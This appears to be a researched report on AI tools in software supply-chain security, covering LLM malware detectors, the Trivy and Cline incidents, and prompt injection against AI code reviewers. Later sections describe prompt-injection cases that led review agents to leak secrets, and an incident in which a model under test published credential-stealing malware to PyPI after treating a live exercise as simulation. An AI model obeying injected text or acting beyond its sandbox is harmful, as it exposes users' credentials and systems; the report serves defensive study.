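A vetting system first has to select which code to analyze, because some packages are far too long for any language model and most of their code has nothing to do with security. In *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) traced how information moves through npm packages, from where the code collects it to where the code could do harm with it, such as a network connection. Their system kept only the lines along those routes, which cut the average amount of text by 99.75 percent.

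A small language model then scored each excerpt from 0 to 1 for how malicious it looked. Each package was given the score of its worst excerpt, and 0.8 or more counted as malicious. This correctly classified 87 percent of packages, compared with 75 percent when the same model read the code in equal-sized pieces. But the tracing worked on only 2,537 of more than 7,000 packages, so a registry would need another method for the rest.

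Acting on a wrong verdict from the system can block a harmless release and delay an urgent security fix, or let a harmful release through and expose everyone who installs it. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) proposes that a fast scanner should clear most packages, an AI system should investigate the rest, and a person should make the final decision using the AI's report. npm's scan already sends some packages to human reviewers. How well human review works depends heavily on how many packages reach the reviewers and how useful the reports are.

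### Thirteen models on Python packages

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on packages from PyPI, the main Python registry. Twelve were open models that anyone can download, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025. All of them are well behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers had 370 malicious packages and 3,700 harmless ones. To save money, they ran the main test on one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, because they were trying every model with five styles of prompt and up to three settings for randomness.

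The models classified each file as malicious or not. Their F1 score combines the share of malicious files they flagged with the share of flagged files that were malicious, and a score of 1 means no mistakes. Average scores ranged from 0.40 for a small Google model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1.

Most of the mistakes were false alarms. In 51 percent of the combinations of model, prompt and setting, more than half the alarms were false. When the prompt included worked examples, most models did little better than a program that labels everything malicious. One model, given the same prompt, scored 0 at one randomness setting and 1 at another.

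In a second task, the models read all 370 malicious packages and had to identify what made each one malicious from a list of 47 signs. They missed 59 percent of the signs present. They did fairly well when the evidence was in the code itself, such as an instruction to run a system command, but much worse when the task required outside knowledge, such as recognising that a package's name imitated a popular one. They also reported signs that were not there, often because they had seen an ordinary command that malware also uses.

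Average scores on this task fell from nearly 0.5 on shorter packages to 0.38 on those with more than 34 lines. Since 34 lines is still very little code, scores will probably be lower still on packages with thousands of lines. Larger models were not reliably better. Ryan and colleagues conclude that models can pick out suspicious packages, but that a person should confirm every alarm and not rely on the model's explanation.

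The main test has so few files that even a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. A detector that misses a quarter of all malware would still catch all 10 malicious files about 6 percent of the time. One that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless packages would make no mistakes on the 93 in the test about 39 percent of the time. The test therefore can't distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent, which is an enormous difference for a registry.

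### When nearly every release is harmless

Suppose 1,000 out of a million releases are malicious, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 9 percent of its alarms are correct. If it wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the harmless releases, the false alarms drop to 999 and about 49 percent of its alarms are correct.

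Catching more malware would hardly reduce the share of false alarms. A detector that caught all 1,000 malicious releases but still wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless releases would be right in 9.1 percent of its alarms, up from 8.7 percent. It would also stop 50 more attacks, which may matter more to users than the reviewers' workload does.

At ten minutes each, 9,990 false alarms would take one reviewer about 42 working weeks, and 999 would take about four. People who see mostly false alarms may also stop taking alarms seriously. Guo and colleagues say some organisations respond by turning their scanners off or making them more permissive.

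Nobody knows the true share of malicious releases. Ryan and colleagues used the size of the PyPI registry and a list of known malware to estimate that it has about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one, which is a much higher share of malware than one in 1,000. But many releases are updates to established packages, and these updates are probably malicious much less often than new packages are.

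Even a ratio of 73 harmless packages to each malicious one is harder than the test, which had about nine harmless files for each malicious one. A model that caught all 10 malicious files in the test and wrongly flagged 10 of the 93 harmless ones would be right in half of its alarms. With the same error rates at 73 to one, only about one alarm in nine would be right.

### Better scores and a live trial

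Newer systems raise far fewer false alarms, at least on test sets. Guo and colleagues built one, PyGuard, by studying the mistakes of older scanners. They ran four of these scanners on 18,137 packages and used a language model to translate the suspicious code into short sequences of actions, such as reading a file and then sending it to a web address. They extracted 304 patterns from these sequences, and most of the patterns appeared only in malicious code or only in harmless code. If a new package matches a pattern found in only one kind of code, PyGuard classifies it immediately. Otherwise, a language model compares the package with similar cases from the collection.

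In a test on 4,757 other packages, PyGuard missed 19 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, while GPT-4.1 alone missed 34 and raised 115. All 19 packages that PyGuard missed kept their harmful code outside the Python code it examines. Because attackers reuse so much code, many of the test packages probably contained copies of malware from the first collection, which would make the test easier. On a set of more recent packages, PyGuard missed about 6 percent of the malicious ones and GPT-4.1 alone missed 21 percent, so the patterns seem to help with newer malware too.

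Toda and Mori's system, CHASE, uses three AI agents. One plans the analysis and gives tasks to the other two. Of those, one decodes disguised code, and the other looks up web addresses to see whether security companies have reported them. Toda and Mori tested CHASE on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages from PyPI. It correctly identified 492 of the malicious packages and ran out of time on the other eight, which it got right on later attempts. It also flagged two harmless packages because it mistook careless code for malicious code.

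Three security professionals read CHASE's reports on three packages. They rated the reports on the two malicious packages fairly well, but CHASE tended to exaggerate the risks in the harmless one, which would be unhelpful to a reviewer who has to clear a harmless package quickly.

If the rates from these tests held for the million releases in the example, the results would be:

| Detector | Malicious releases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
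| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 984 | about 48,000 | 2% |
| PyGuard | 991 | about 800 | about 55% |
| CHASE | 984 | about 800 | about 55% |

The PyGuard and CHASE rows each depend on just two false alarms, so the true rates could easily be several times higher.

Scanning takes a manageable amount of time and money. PyGuard takes about 34 seconds and 2.3 cents per package, or $23,000 for a million packages. CHASE takes a median of 4.5 minutes per package and can examine ten at a time on one server. A million packages would therefore take that server more than ten months, which is one reason to screen packages with a faster scanner first.

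Researchers had already labelled the packages in these test sets as malicious or harmless. A live registry is harder because its packages are not labelled in advance and attackers keep changing their code. Toda and Mori have not tried CHASE on a live registry, but Guo and colleagues ran PyGuard on new PyPI packages from March to June 2024. It flagged 233 of 8,249 packages. PyPI's staff confirmed and removed 219 that were missing from two major malware databases, so at least 94 percent of the flagged packages were malicious. Older scanners raised more than 7,342 false alarms over the same period.

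The trial is much better evidence than a test score, although it must have used a different model from the later tests, because GPT-4.1 did not exist in 2024. The setting also favoured PyGuard, because at least one in 38 of the new packages was malicious. If the trial's 14 other alarms were all false, only about a third of PyGuard's alarms would be correct when one release in 1,000 is malicious. The trial also can't show how much malware PyGuard missed, because someone would have to check the roughly 8,000 packages it did not flag. PyGuard found the malware only after publication, and the 219 packages were downloaded 39,420 times in three months.

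Results for npm are similar but come only from collected samples. PyGuard classified 98 percent of 1,762 npm packages correctly, using patterns learned from Python. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, who work for a company that sells package scanning, tested two types of scanner with three models on 512 files that are hard to process. The scanners analysed only 69 to 86 percent of them. After a program called CASHEWS simplified the code, they analysed at least 98.8 percent, and the share of malicious files they missed fell by up to 18.6 percentage points. Without such a program, a registry has to decide what to do with packages its scanner cannot finish analysing. Holding them all would delay many harmless releases, while accepting them all could let malicious packages through.

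### The Shai-Hulud attacks

Self-spreading attacks on npm give vetting systems very little time, because each infected package steals credentials and uses them to infect others. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues say the first Shai-Hulud wave, in September 2025, reached more than 1,150 packages, about twice some other counts. A second wave ten weeks later reached 796 more and exposed about 14,000 secrets from 487 organisations. By October 2026 there had been several related attacks, and Trent (2026) argued in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* that they had become ordinary.

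Within six minutes on May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript tools. *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) credits an outside researcher at the security company StepSecurity with publicly detecting them within 20 minutes. It is unclear whether an AI tool raised the first alarm. Twenty minutes is fast, but one of the packages gets 12.7 million downloads a week, or about 25,000 every 20 minutes on average, though many of those would have been of older, safe versions.

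Scanning a release before it is published has a big advantage over scanning it afterwards. If npm holds a release for 20 minutes and then blocks it, nobody outside npm has installed it, whereas malware detected 20 minutes after release may already have stolen the credentials it needs to spread. Users can get some of the same protection by waiting a few days before they install new versions.

The TanStack releases also came with valid provenance, a signed record of which project and build pipeline produced a package. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* describes this as the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. The record was accurate, because the releases came through TanStack's own pipeline. The attacker had obtained one of the pipeline's short-lived credentials rather than stealing an npm token. Provenance can show that a package was built in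 the wrong place, but it can't show that the code is safe. A detector that treated valid provenance as evidence of safety would have been more likely to miss this attack. In August, ten malicious versions of a tool called OpenAPI React Query Codegen also appeared with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

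npm had started scanning packages before release by then, but attacks were still getting through. In early August a worm called ChainDrop reached more than 400 packages with two billion monthly installs between them, as Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher count. Either npm's scan missed hundreds of infected packages or it did not yet cover them.

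A smaller case in September is more troubling, because known malware should be the easiest to recognise. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that four npm releases got past the scan with a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented. The security company Aikido found them. But this is weak evidence about AI, since npm's scanner may not use a language model. News reports also cover mainly the attacks that get through, so if npm blocked 100 other copies that week, people outside GitHub might never hear of it.

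### What a reviewer could have seen in XZ Utils

Worms spread quickly and do obvious damage, but the XZ Utils attacker spent more than two years preparing a backdoor and carefully hid it.

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the original maintainer to accept more help, and he eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let anyone with a particular secret key take control of affected servers remotely.

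In March, Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Linux were using too much processing power, and he traced the problem to a backdoor in XZ Utils. Nobody had found it by reviewing the changes. When the public learned of the backdoor on March 29, it was in development versions of several major Linux systems but had not spread widely to computers in everyday use.

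A reviewer who read every change to the public source code would have seen only part of the attack. Much of the harmful code was in two compressed files, which look like meaningless data and are normal in a compression project. Jia Tan left the script that activated them out of the repository and included it only in the separate release files that Linux distributors downloaded. An AI reviewer checking only the repository would have missed the script, just as a person would.

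A system that compared the XZ Utils release files with the repository could have found the extra script. But release files often contain automatically generated material that the repository lacks, so flagging every difference would produce many false alarms. The system would also have had to work out what the script did. Scanners at npm or PyPI would not normally have seen the script, because Linux distributors took XZ Utils directly from the project.

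Freund's discovery suggests watching how software behaves as well as reading its code. An AI agent could run each new version, compare it with the last and investigate any unexplained slowdown. Most slowdowns have innocent causes, so this too would raise false alarms, but an agent could investigate many more of them than a person has time to. It would be hard to test whether current models could have caught this backdoor, because their training data probably includes descriptions of it.

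### AI review as a gate

AI review of proposed changes can stop only attacks that appear in those changes. It would have been a poor defence against the XZ Utils backdoor, and probably against the TanStack attack, which reached users through the release pipeline without anyone approving the malicious code. It could do more against a stranger who submits a harmful change and hopes a busy maintainer will accept it.

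The evidence for AI code review comes mostly from accidental flaws or imitations of them. In DARPA's competition, AI did well at checking recent code changes, although the teams still missed some planted flaws. Anthropic's own code now gets more review comments. Neither result measures how often an AI reviewer would notice a change designed to look innocent.

An AI reviewer would probably do worse against such changes. In a public project, contributors can usually read the reviewer's comments, so an attacker can learn from a failed attempt. A human maintainer might become suspicious of someone who keeps resubmitting the same odd change, but an AI reviewer can detect the repetition only if it has a record of the earlier attempts.

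The benefit of AI review also depends heavily on whether people keep reviewing. Suppose a human reviewer catches half of all malicious changes and an AI reviewer catches 90 percent. If their misses are independent, 5 percent of malicious changes get past both. If the human starts trusting the AI and stops looking, 10 percent get through, which is still far fewer than the 50 percent the human alone would miss. But an attacker who has found a way to fool the AI now succeeds every time, whereas the human alone would have stopped half of those attempts. AI review would then block most crude attacks but make it easier for the most capable attackers to succeed.

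Projects on GitHub face this choice in practice because a setting lets Copilot's approval count toward the approvals a change needs. A project that turns the setting on can keep the human check by also requiring a person's approval, as long as that person still reads the change.

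## What does an attacker gain by compromising a security tool?

A security tool has to read the code it checks, and most companies want it to check all their code. This makes it a good target whether or not it uses AI. An attacker who compromises a date library reaches only the programs that use it, but one scanner can run in the build pipelines of many companies with otherwise unrelated products.

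The scanner may also be able to read the credentials that those pipelines hold. People expect a scanner to open every file and connect to the internet for the latest list of flaws, so theft can look like normal scanning. They also have good reason to install its updates quickly, since an outdated scanner misses new flaws. According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), a criminal group has targeted widely used developer and security tools and stolen cloud credentials from the people who run them.

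Suppose a scanner runs once a day in each of 10,000 pipelines, at random times. If an attacker alters the scanner for three hours, the altered version will run in about 1,250 of them. If one in ten of those pipelines can publish a component of its own, the attacker can poison about 125 more components, whose users may have more credentials to steal.

### The Trivy attack of March 2026

Trivy is a free scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. It doesn't need a language model, so the attack on it is a useful baseline for judging AI tools. The security company ARMO (2026) counts more than 100 million downloads of Trivy from Docker Hub, a public store of ready-to-run software.

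Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when intruders exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build pipeline to steal a powerful access token. According to BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026), the company's own scanner had identified this weakness months earlier, but nobody had fixed it. Aqua, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the break-in on March 1 and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers kept their access.

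On March 19, TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy and tamper with two add-ons that many projects use to install and run Trivy in their GitHub pipelines. In one add-on, TeamPCP linked 76 of the 77 existing version names to malicious code, so a company that had used the same version for years could receive it without changing anything. The altered scanner stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

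Trivy's developers noticed the compromise within about three hours. The periods below come from Aqua, Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The LiteLLM update concerns a component that the attackers poisoned five days later.

| Altered software | First available (UTC) | Period of exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivy program | March 19, 18:22 | about 3 hours |
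| Add-on that installs Trivy | March 19, 17:43 | about 4 hours |
| Add-on that runs Trivy | March 19, 17:43 | about 12 hours |
| Trivy on Docker Hub | March 19, 18:24 | about 79 hours |
| LiteLLM on PyPI | March 24, 10:39 | about 40 minutes |

The Docker Hub period is so long partly because the attackers got back into Aqua's systems on March 22 and published two more malicious versions. They also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public that day.

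Aqua found no sign that the attack had affected its paid products. It builds those separately and adopts new versions of the free scanner only after a delay and a security review. The delay probably helped, as does Dependabot's three-day wait before proposing an update.

### From one victim to the next

LiteLLM is a Python component that lets a program use AI models from many companies. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) puts its downloads at 95 million in the month before the attack. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy as a security check in their build pipeline, and they believe the attackers got in through it. The attackers then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, and those versions stole credentials too.

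PyPI blocked the bad versions after 40 minutes, as LiteLLM (2026) explained at a meeting for its users. Some accounts say they were available for about five hours, which counts the time until PyPI deleted them, by 16:00 UTC. At the average rate, people and automated systems would have downloaded LiteLLM about 88,000 times in 40 minutes, but many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions.

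The day before, attackers had altered a scanner from Checkmarx, another security company, according to Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM*. By March 27, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) also listed a component from the communications company Telnyx and packages from five npm publishers.

*Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who describes the campaign as a cycle in which the attackers use credentials stolen through one poisoned tool to poison the next. Such a campaign can keep growing as long as each poisoned tool leads, on average, to more than one other. Later victims may also take much less effort to compromise than the first, because the attackers don't have to break in from scratch each time.

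The European Commission is the best-documented victim. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy. The Commission received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal updates, and the attackers obtained a key to one of its Amazon cloud accounts on March 19, the day of the Trivy attack. They then searched for more credentials with TruffleHog, a tool that security teams use to find exposed secrets.

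The Commission's security staff received the first alerts on March 24 and shut off the stolen key the next day. The malicious Trivy program was available for only about three hours, but the key it may have stolen gave the attackers up to six days of access. They took data from websites belonging to as many as 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, at least 29 of them other EU bodies. On March 28 another criminal group, ShinyHunters, published about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content.

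The attackers could have used the key to get into other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU had found no sign that they did. They didn't alter any websites or take them offline, and most of the nearly 52,000 email files were automated notifications with little in them.

Other victims have said less in public. Hartman (2026) names Mercor, an AI company, as the first to confirm that the campaign had affected it. GitHub was a later victim, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026).

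Australian police estimate that the whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations, exposed more than 500,000 credentials and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to clean up. Assuming $200 million across 1,000 organisations, the average clean-up cost $200,000. These numbers are rough. Police put the stolen data at 300 gigabytes or more, but the Commission's files alone come to 340 gigabytes when uncompressed. According to Kaspersky, the attackers had claimed to have more than half a million accounts, so the police may have based their estimate of credentials partly on that claim.

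Attackers also risk prison. In August Australia charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with offences connected to the campaign. Information Age reports that US prosecutors have indicted one of them, whom the FBI calls the group's alleged leader. Krebs had learned the 21-year-old's identity by June and thinks clues the leader left behind probably led police to him.

The attackers may have had help from AI. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) describes a GitHub account that attacked seven projects in late February and ran its own code in five, including Trivy. The account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" powered by Claude Opus 4.5. Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* traces the February and March incidents to one root cause, and Kaspersky attributes both to TeamPCP.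 It is unclear whether the group ran the account or only used what the account stole.

A smaller attack used a tampered Trivy extension for code editors, which tried to enlist the AI assistants on developers' computers through prompt injection. Robert (2026) reports that the extension was available for about 34 hours, with no known public trace of a successful theft. The much larger theft in March used ordinary malware. Replacing Trivy with an AI scanner that had the same access would not have prevented it.

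### An AI reviewer with access to a million repositories

CodeRabbit sells an AI system that reviews pull requests. In January 2025, Nils Amiet, a researcher at the security company Kudelski, tested whether an outsider could take control of it. He reported his findings to CodeRabbit before publishing them.

Besides its language model, CodeRabbit runs dozens of ordinary programs that check code for mistakes. Some of these can run code from the project under review. CodeRabbit was supposed to keep them all in a sandbox, away from its own systems, but the Ruby checker was running outside it. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) describes signing up for a free trial and submitting a pull request that made this checker run his code on the company's servers.

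The server held credentials for CodeRabbit's database and its OpenAI and Anthropic accounts, along with the private key that CodeRabbit used to identify itself to GitHub. Customers had given CodeRabbit permission to read and change their code, and anyone with the key could do the same, even in private repositories. An attacker could have replaced the files that popular projects offer for download. GitHub's access tokens for CodeRabbit expired within ten minutes, but an attacker could have used the key to get new ones at any time.

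The figure of a million repositories comes from CodeRabbit's website. Amiet notes that it probably includes some on services other than GitHub, which the GitHub key would not give access to. More than 80,000 GitHub users and organisations had installed CodeRabbit. Amiet checked only a couple of installations, to avoid disrupting the service, so he confirmed that the key worked but not exactly how many repositories it gave access to.

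CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls the missing sandbox "an oversight on our part". The company says it turned off the Ruby checker within an hour of Amiet's report, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and moved the checker into the sandbox within 12. It then added automatic checks to keep any other program from running outside the sandbox. Its investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data or done anything malicious. In the post's subtitle, the company claims that nobody accessed customer data, which is much harder to establish.

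Amiet praised CodeRabbit's response. He had earlier found two flaws in another AI reviewer, Qodo Merge, and he wrote in August 2025 that some other companies he had contacted never replied and that their products were still vulnerable. CodeRabbit's mistake was therefore probably not isolated, although we can't estimate how common such flaws are from a few products chosen by one researcher.

The language model did not cause this flaw. A service that ran only the Ruby checker could have made the same sandboxing mistake. AI did help make CodeRabbit popular enough to be worth attacking. Customers also gave it permission to change their code, which a tool that only comments on pull requests would not need.

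### Detecting an attack without stopping it

Amiet confirms that while his code was running on CodeRabbit's servers, the company's AI reviewer posted a comment on his pull request warning of a critical security risk. The warning had no effect on the Ruby checker, which ran the code anyway, and its most likely reader was the person who wrote the attack.

A more accurate model would have made no difference here. If CodeRabbit had waited for the model's result before running anything else, it might have stopped Amiet, but an attacker who fooled the model would still have got in. A working sandbox would have protected the credentials even if the model had detected nothing. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe unless we also know what happens after it detects an attack and before any damage is done.

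The same gap appears in the Trivy attack. A scanner had found the weakness in Trivy's pipeline months before anyone exploited it, and the European Commission's alerts came five days after attackers stole its key. The alerts still let the Commission cut off the attackers before they did more.

Malicious packages can compromise the scanners that inspect them. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an accident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Anthropic was testing the hacking skills of its model Claude Mythos 5 in an environment that was meant to be isolated but was connected to the real internet. The model treated the exercise as a simulation and published a Python package on PyPI that stole credentials. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them was a security company's scanner, and the credentials stolen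 from it gave access to further systems.

Nobody had set out to attack the security company. The malware came from AI, but the scanner was exposed in an ordinary way. A scanner may need to run a package to see what it does, and if the package can access real credentials while it runs, inspecting a malicious package can be as dangerous as installing it.

### The supply of AI coding tools

Coding agents used as AI defenders, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, often run on a developer's computer and can do much of what the developer can do there. They also have their own supply chains, including third-party plugins.

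*Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported on November 2, 2026, that an attacker had published a malicious Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. The extension collected information about the computer it was on and tried to open a connection that would let an outsider control it. Ordinary malware does the same, and the main thing AI added was probably a popular name that developers would trust.

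Plugin4Shell, which researchers at AIR Security disclosed in September 2026, was a flaw in how four coding agents installed plugins. A marketplace can approve one version of a plugin and record its fingerprint so that users receive only that version. Trent explains that the agents requested the approved version but never checked the code they received against the fingerprint. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the agent reported that it had installed the approved version.

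Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced a harmless plugin with a malicious one without the user doing anything. The attacker would first have needed control of a plugin that people used. Gaining that control is hard, but TeamPCP repeatedly overcame similar obstacles.

AIR Security built working demonstrations in May and reported the flaw to the companies in June. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. Microsoft had not released a fix for GitHub Copilot when the flaw became public, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. Trent describes no attacks that used the flaw, so Plugin4Shell counts as a research demonstration. The missing check was an ordinary programming error, and AI made it more serious mainly because a coding agent can do so much on the user's behalf.

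Developers can also give agents "skills", bundles of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which about 13 percent of skills had a critical problem, and a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 640. The first figure is much higher partly because it includes careless mistakes, such as leaving a password in the file. The second is probably too low because it includes only confirmed cases.

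An attacker can also take over an AI assistant that a developer is already using and have it recommend malware. Trent reports that in September Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, described a break-in at a software provider where an attacker had hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a poisoned PyPI package containing a familiar type of malware, which stole credentials and source code once installed. The attacker then released the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through about 100 of the provider's internal repositories and poisoned a package published under the provider's name.

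## What happens when an AI agent obeys the text it inspects?

The mistakes that exposed Trivy and CodeRabbit could have happened in tools without a language model. Prompt injection is specific to AI, because it relies on a model following instructions in text that it should only inspect. Many companies can lower this risk by keeping outsiders' documents away from their AI systems, but AI defenders can't do the same because their job requires them to read what outsiders wrote.

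Source code contains a lot of harmless text that looks like instructions, such as comments with directions for the next developer and package descriptions with installation steps. A filter that removed all such text would remove much of what a reviewer needs to read.

### The confused deputy

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written website passes them to its database to run. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

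A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text it has received so far. Developers can train it to prioritize the operator's instructions, or mark which text came from outside. These measures reduce the chance that the model will follow a stranger's instruction, but don't eliminate it. Blocking known attack phrases is less effective, because attackers can keep rewording them.

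David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone gets a program to do something for them that it is allowed to do and they aren't. Suppose a company's backup program can read every file, and an employee who isn't allowed to see the payroll asks it to copy the payroll into his folder. The program makes the copy because it has permission to read the file. The usual fix is to have the program check the permissions of the person asking. That requires knowing who is asking, and an AI reviewer can't reliably tell its operator's request from one hidden in a pull request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection as completely as developers fixed SQL injection.

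### Three conditions that are dangerous together

A hijacked agent can do only what its access allows. The danger becomes serious when it reads untrusted input, can access secrets, and can act or send data out.

If an AI reviewer for the date library can read pull requests and post comments but holds no secrets, an attacker who hijacks it can do little more than post a misleading comment. If the maintainer also gives it access to her npm token, the attacker may be able to make it reveal the token and then publish a malicious release. Giving it the token would be much safer if it read only her own changes, although text from the library's dependencies could still reach it.

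A reviewer has to report what it finds, so it is hard to stop it from sending data out. On a public project, anyone can read its comments, so a reviewer that handles strangers' code and can reach a secret already meets all three conditions. The easiest condition to remove is its access to secrets.

Even without them, an attacker may still get the reviewer to label a harmful change safe. That could help get the change accepted in a project that counts Copilot's approval.

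### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with more than five million installations. In December 2025 its developers added a bot, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report for the bot to read, and the bot could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning that any of them could run commands on the machine the bot used. The bot was a maintenance tool, not a security tool, so the case isn't direct evidence about AI defenders, but a defender that reads untrusted text and can run commands has the same weakness.

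The bot's permissions let it read Cline's code but not change it. However, Cline had not properly separated the bot from the pipeline that published nightly test versions, so someone who controlled the bot could steal the publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for ordinary releases. Someone reviewing only the bot's own permissions would not have seen the danger.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026. According to his account, *Clinejection*, he tried several more times to reach Cline and received only a ticket number. He published the flaw on February 9. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous person told Khan they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced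 all its credentials.

On February 17 someone used the leftover token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity detected it about 14 minutes after it appeared, judging by the times in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, so nearly all of those eight hours came after detection.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. That is plausible because the program normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. But automated systems download packages too, so the downloads probably affected fewer than 4,000 developers.

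The altered package worked as before but also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, without the user's consent. Some developers discussing the case on LWN suspected a prank, because OpenClaw does nothing until someone sets it up. The attacker could just as easily have installed a program that stole credentials.

How the attacker got the token is less certain than many accounts suggest. Cline has confirmed that the bot's flaw put its publishing credentials at risk and that someone later used a token Cline had failed to revoke, but it didn't explain in its post-mortem how that person got the token. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly release process between January 31 and February 3, before he published the flaw. He called the bot "the most obvious path" but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. Theft through the bot fits the timing well,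 but it is still an inference.

Ordinary mistakes also caused much of the damage. Cline left a serious report unanswered for 39 days, and if it had deleted the right token on February 9, that token would have been useless in the attack eight days later. The company did replace the credentials for its code editor extension, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack did not affect the extension. Cline has since removed its AI sorting bots and adopted npm's short-lived credentials. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands.

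### The April 2026 disclosure

Two months later, Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that prompt injection through text posted on GitHub could lead three companies' agents to reveal credentials. One was Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems. In the researchers' tests, an injected prompt could make the tool publish a secret as if it were one of its findings.

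All three companies confirmed the results. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes their responses.

| Agent | Company's response | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code Security Review | Rated the problem critical and blocked one of the agent's tools | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Added protective instructions for the model | $1,337 |
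| GitHub Copilot Agent | Called it a known limitation of the design | $500 |

Guan objected that the changes did not fix the underlying problem. Google's agent kept all its tools, and Anthropic had blocked one tool instead of allowing only those that a security review needs. He believed a modified attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle, but he did not try a full attack after the fix.

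SecurityWeek names no victims. Many projects were probably safer than the demonstrations suggest, because GitHub by default withholds secrets when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the project (OODA Loop, *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*). In Copilot's case, someone on the project also had to assign the attacker's text to the agent.

However, Kelly, writing on the software company Waxell's blog, cites a report in The Register that none of the three companies issued a CVE or a public advisory. Vulnerability scanners rely on such records, so maintainers of projects running an older version might not have learned that they needed to update.

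### How well current models resist

The security company Gray Swan worked with several AI companies and government institutes to run a public competition testing whether models resist malicious instructions in the text they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025, and about 3 percent succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some scenarios involved coding agents, including agents that reviewed pull requests.

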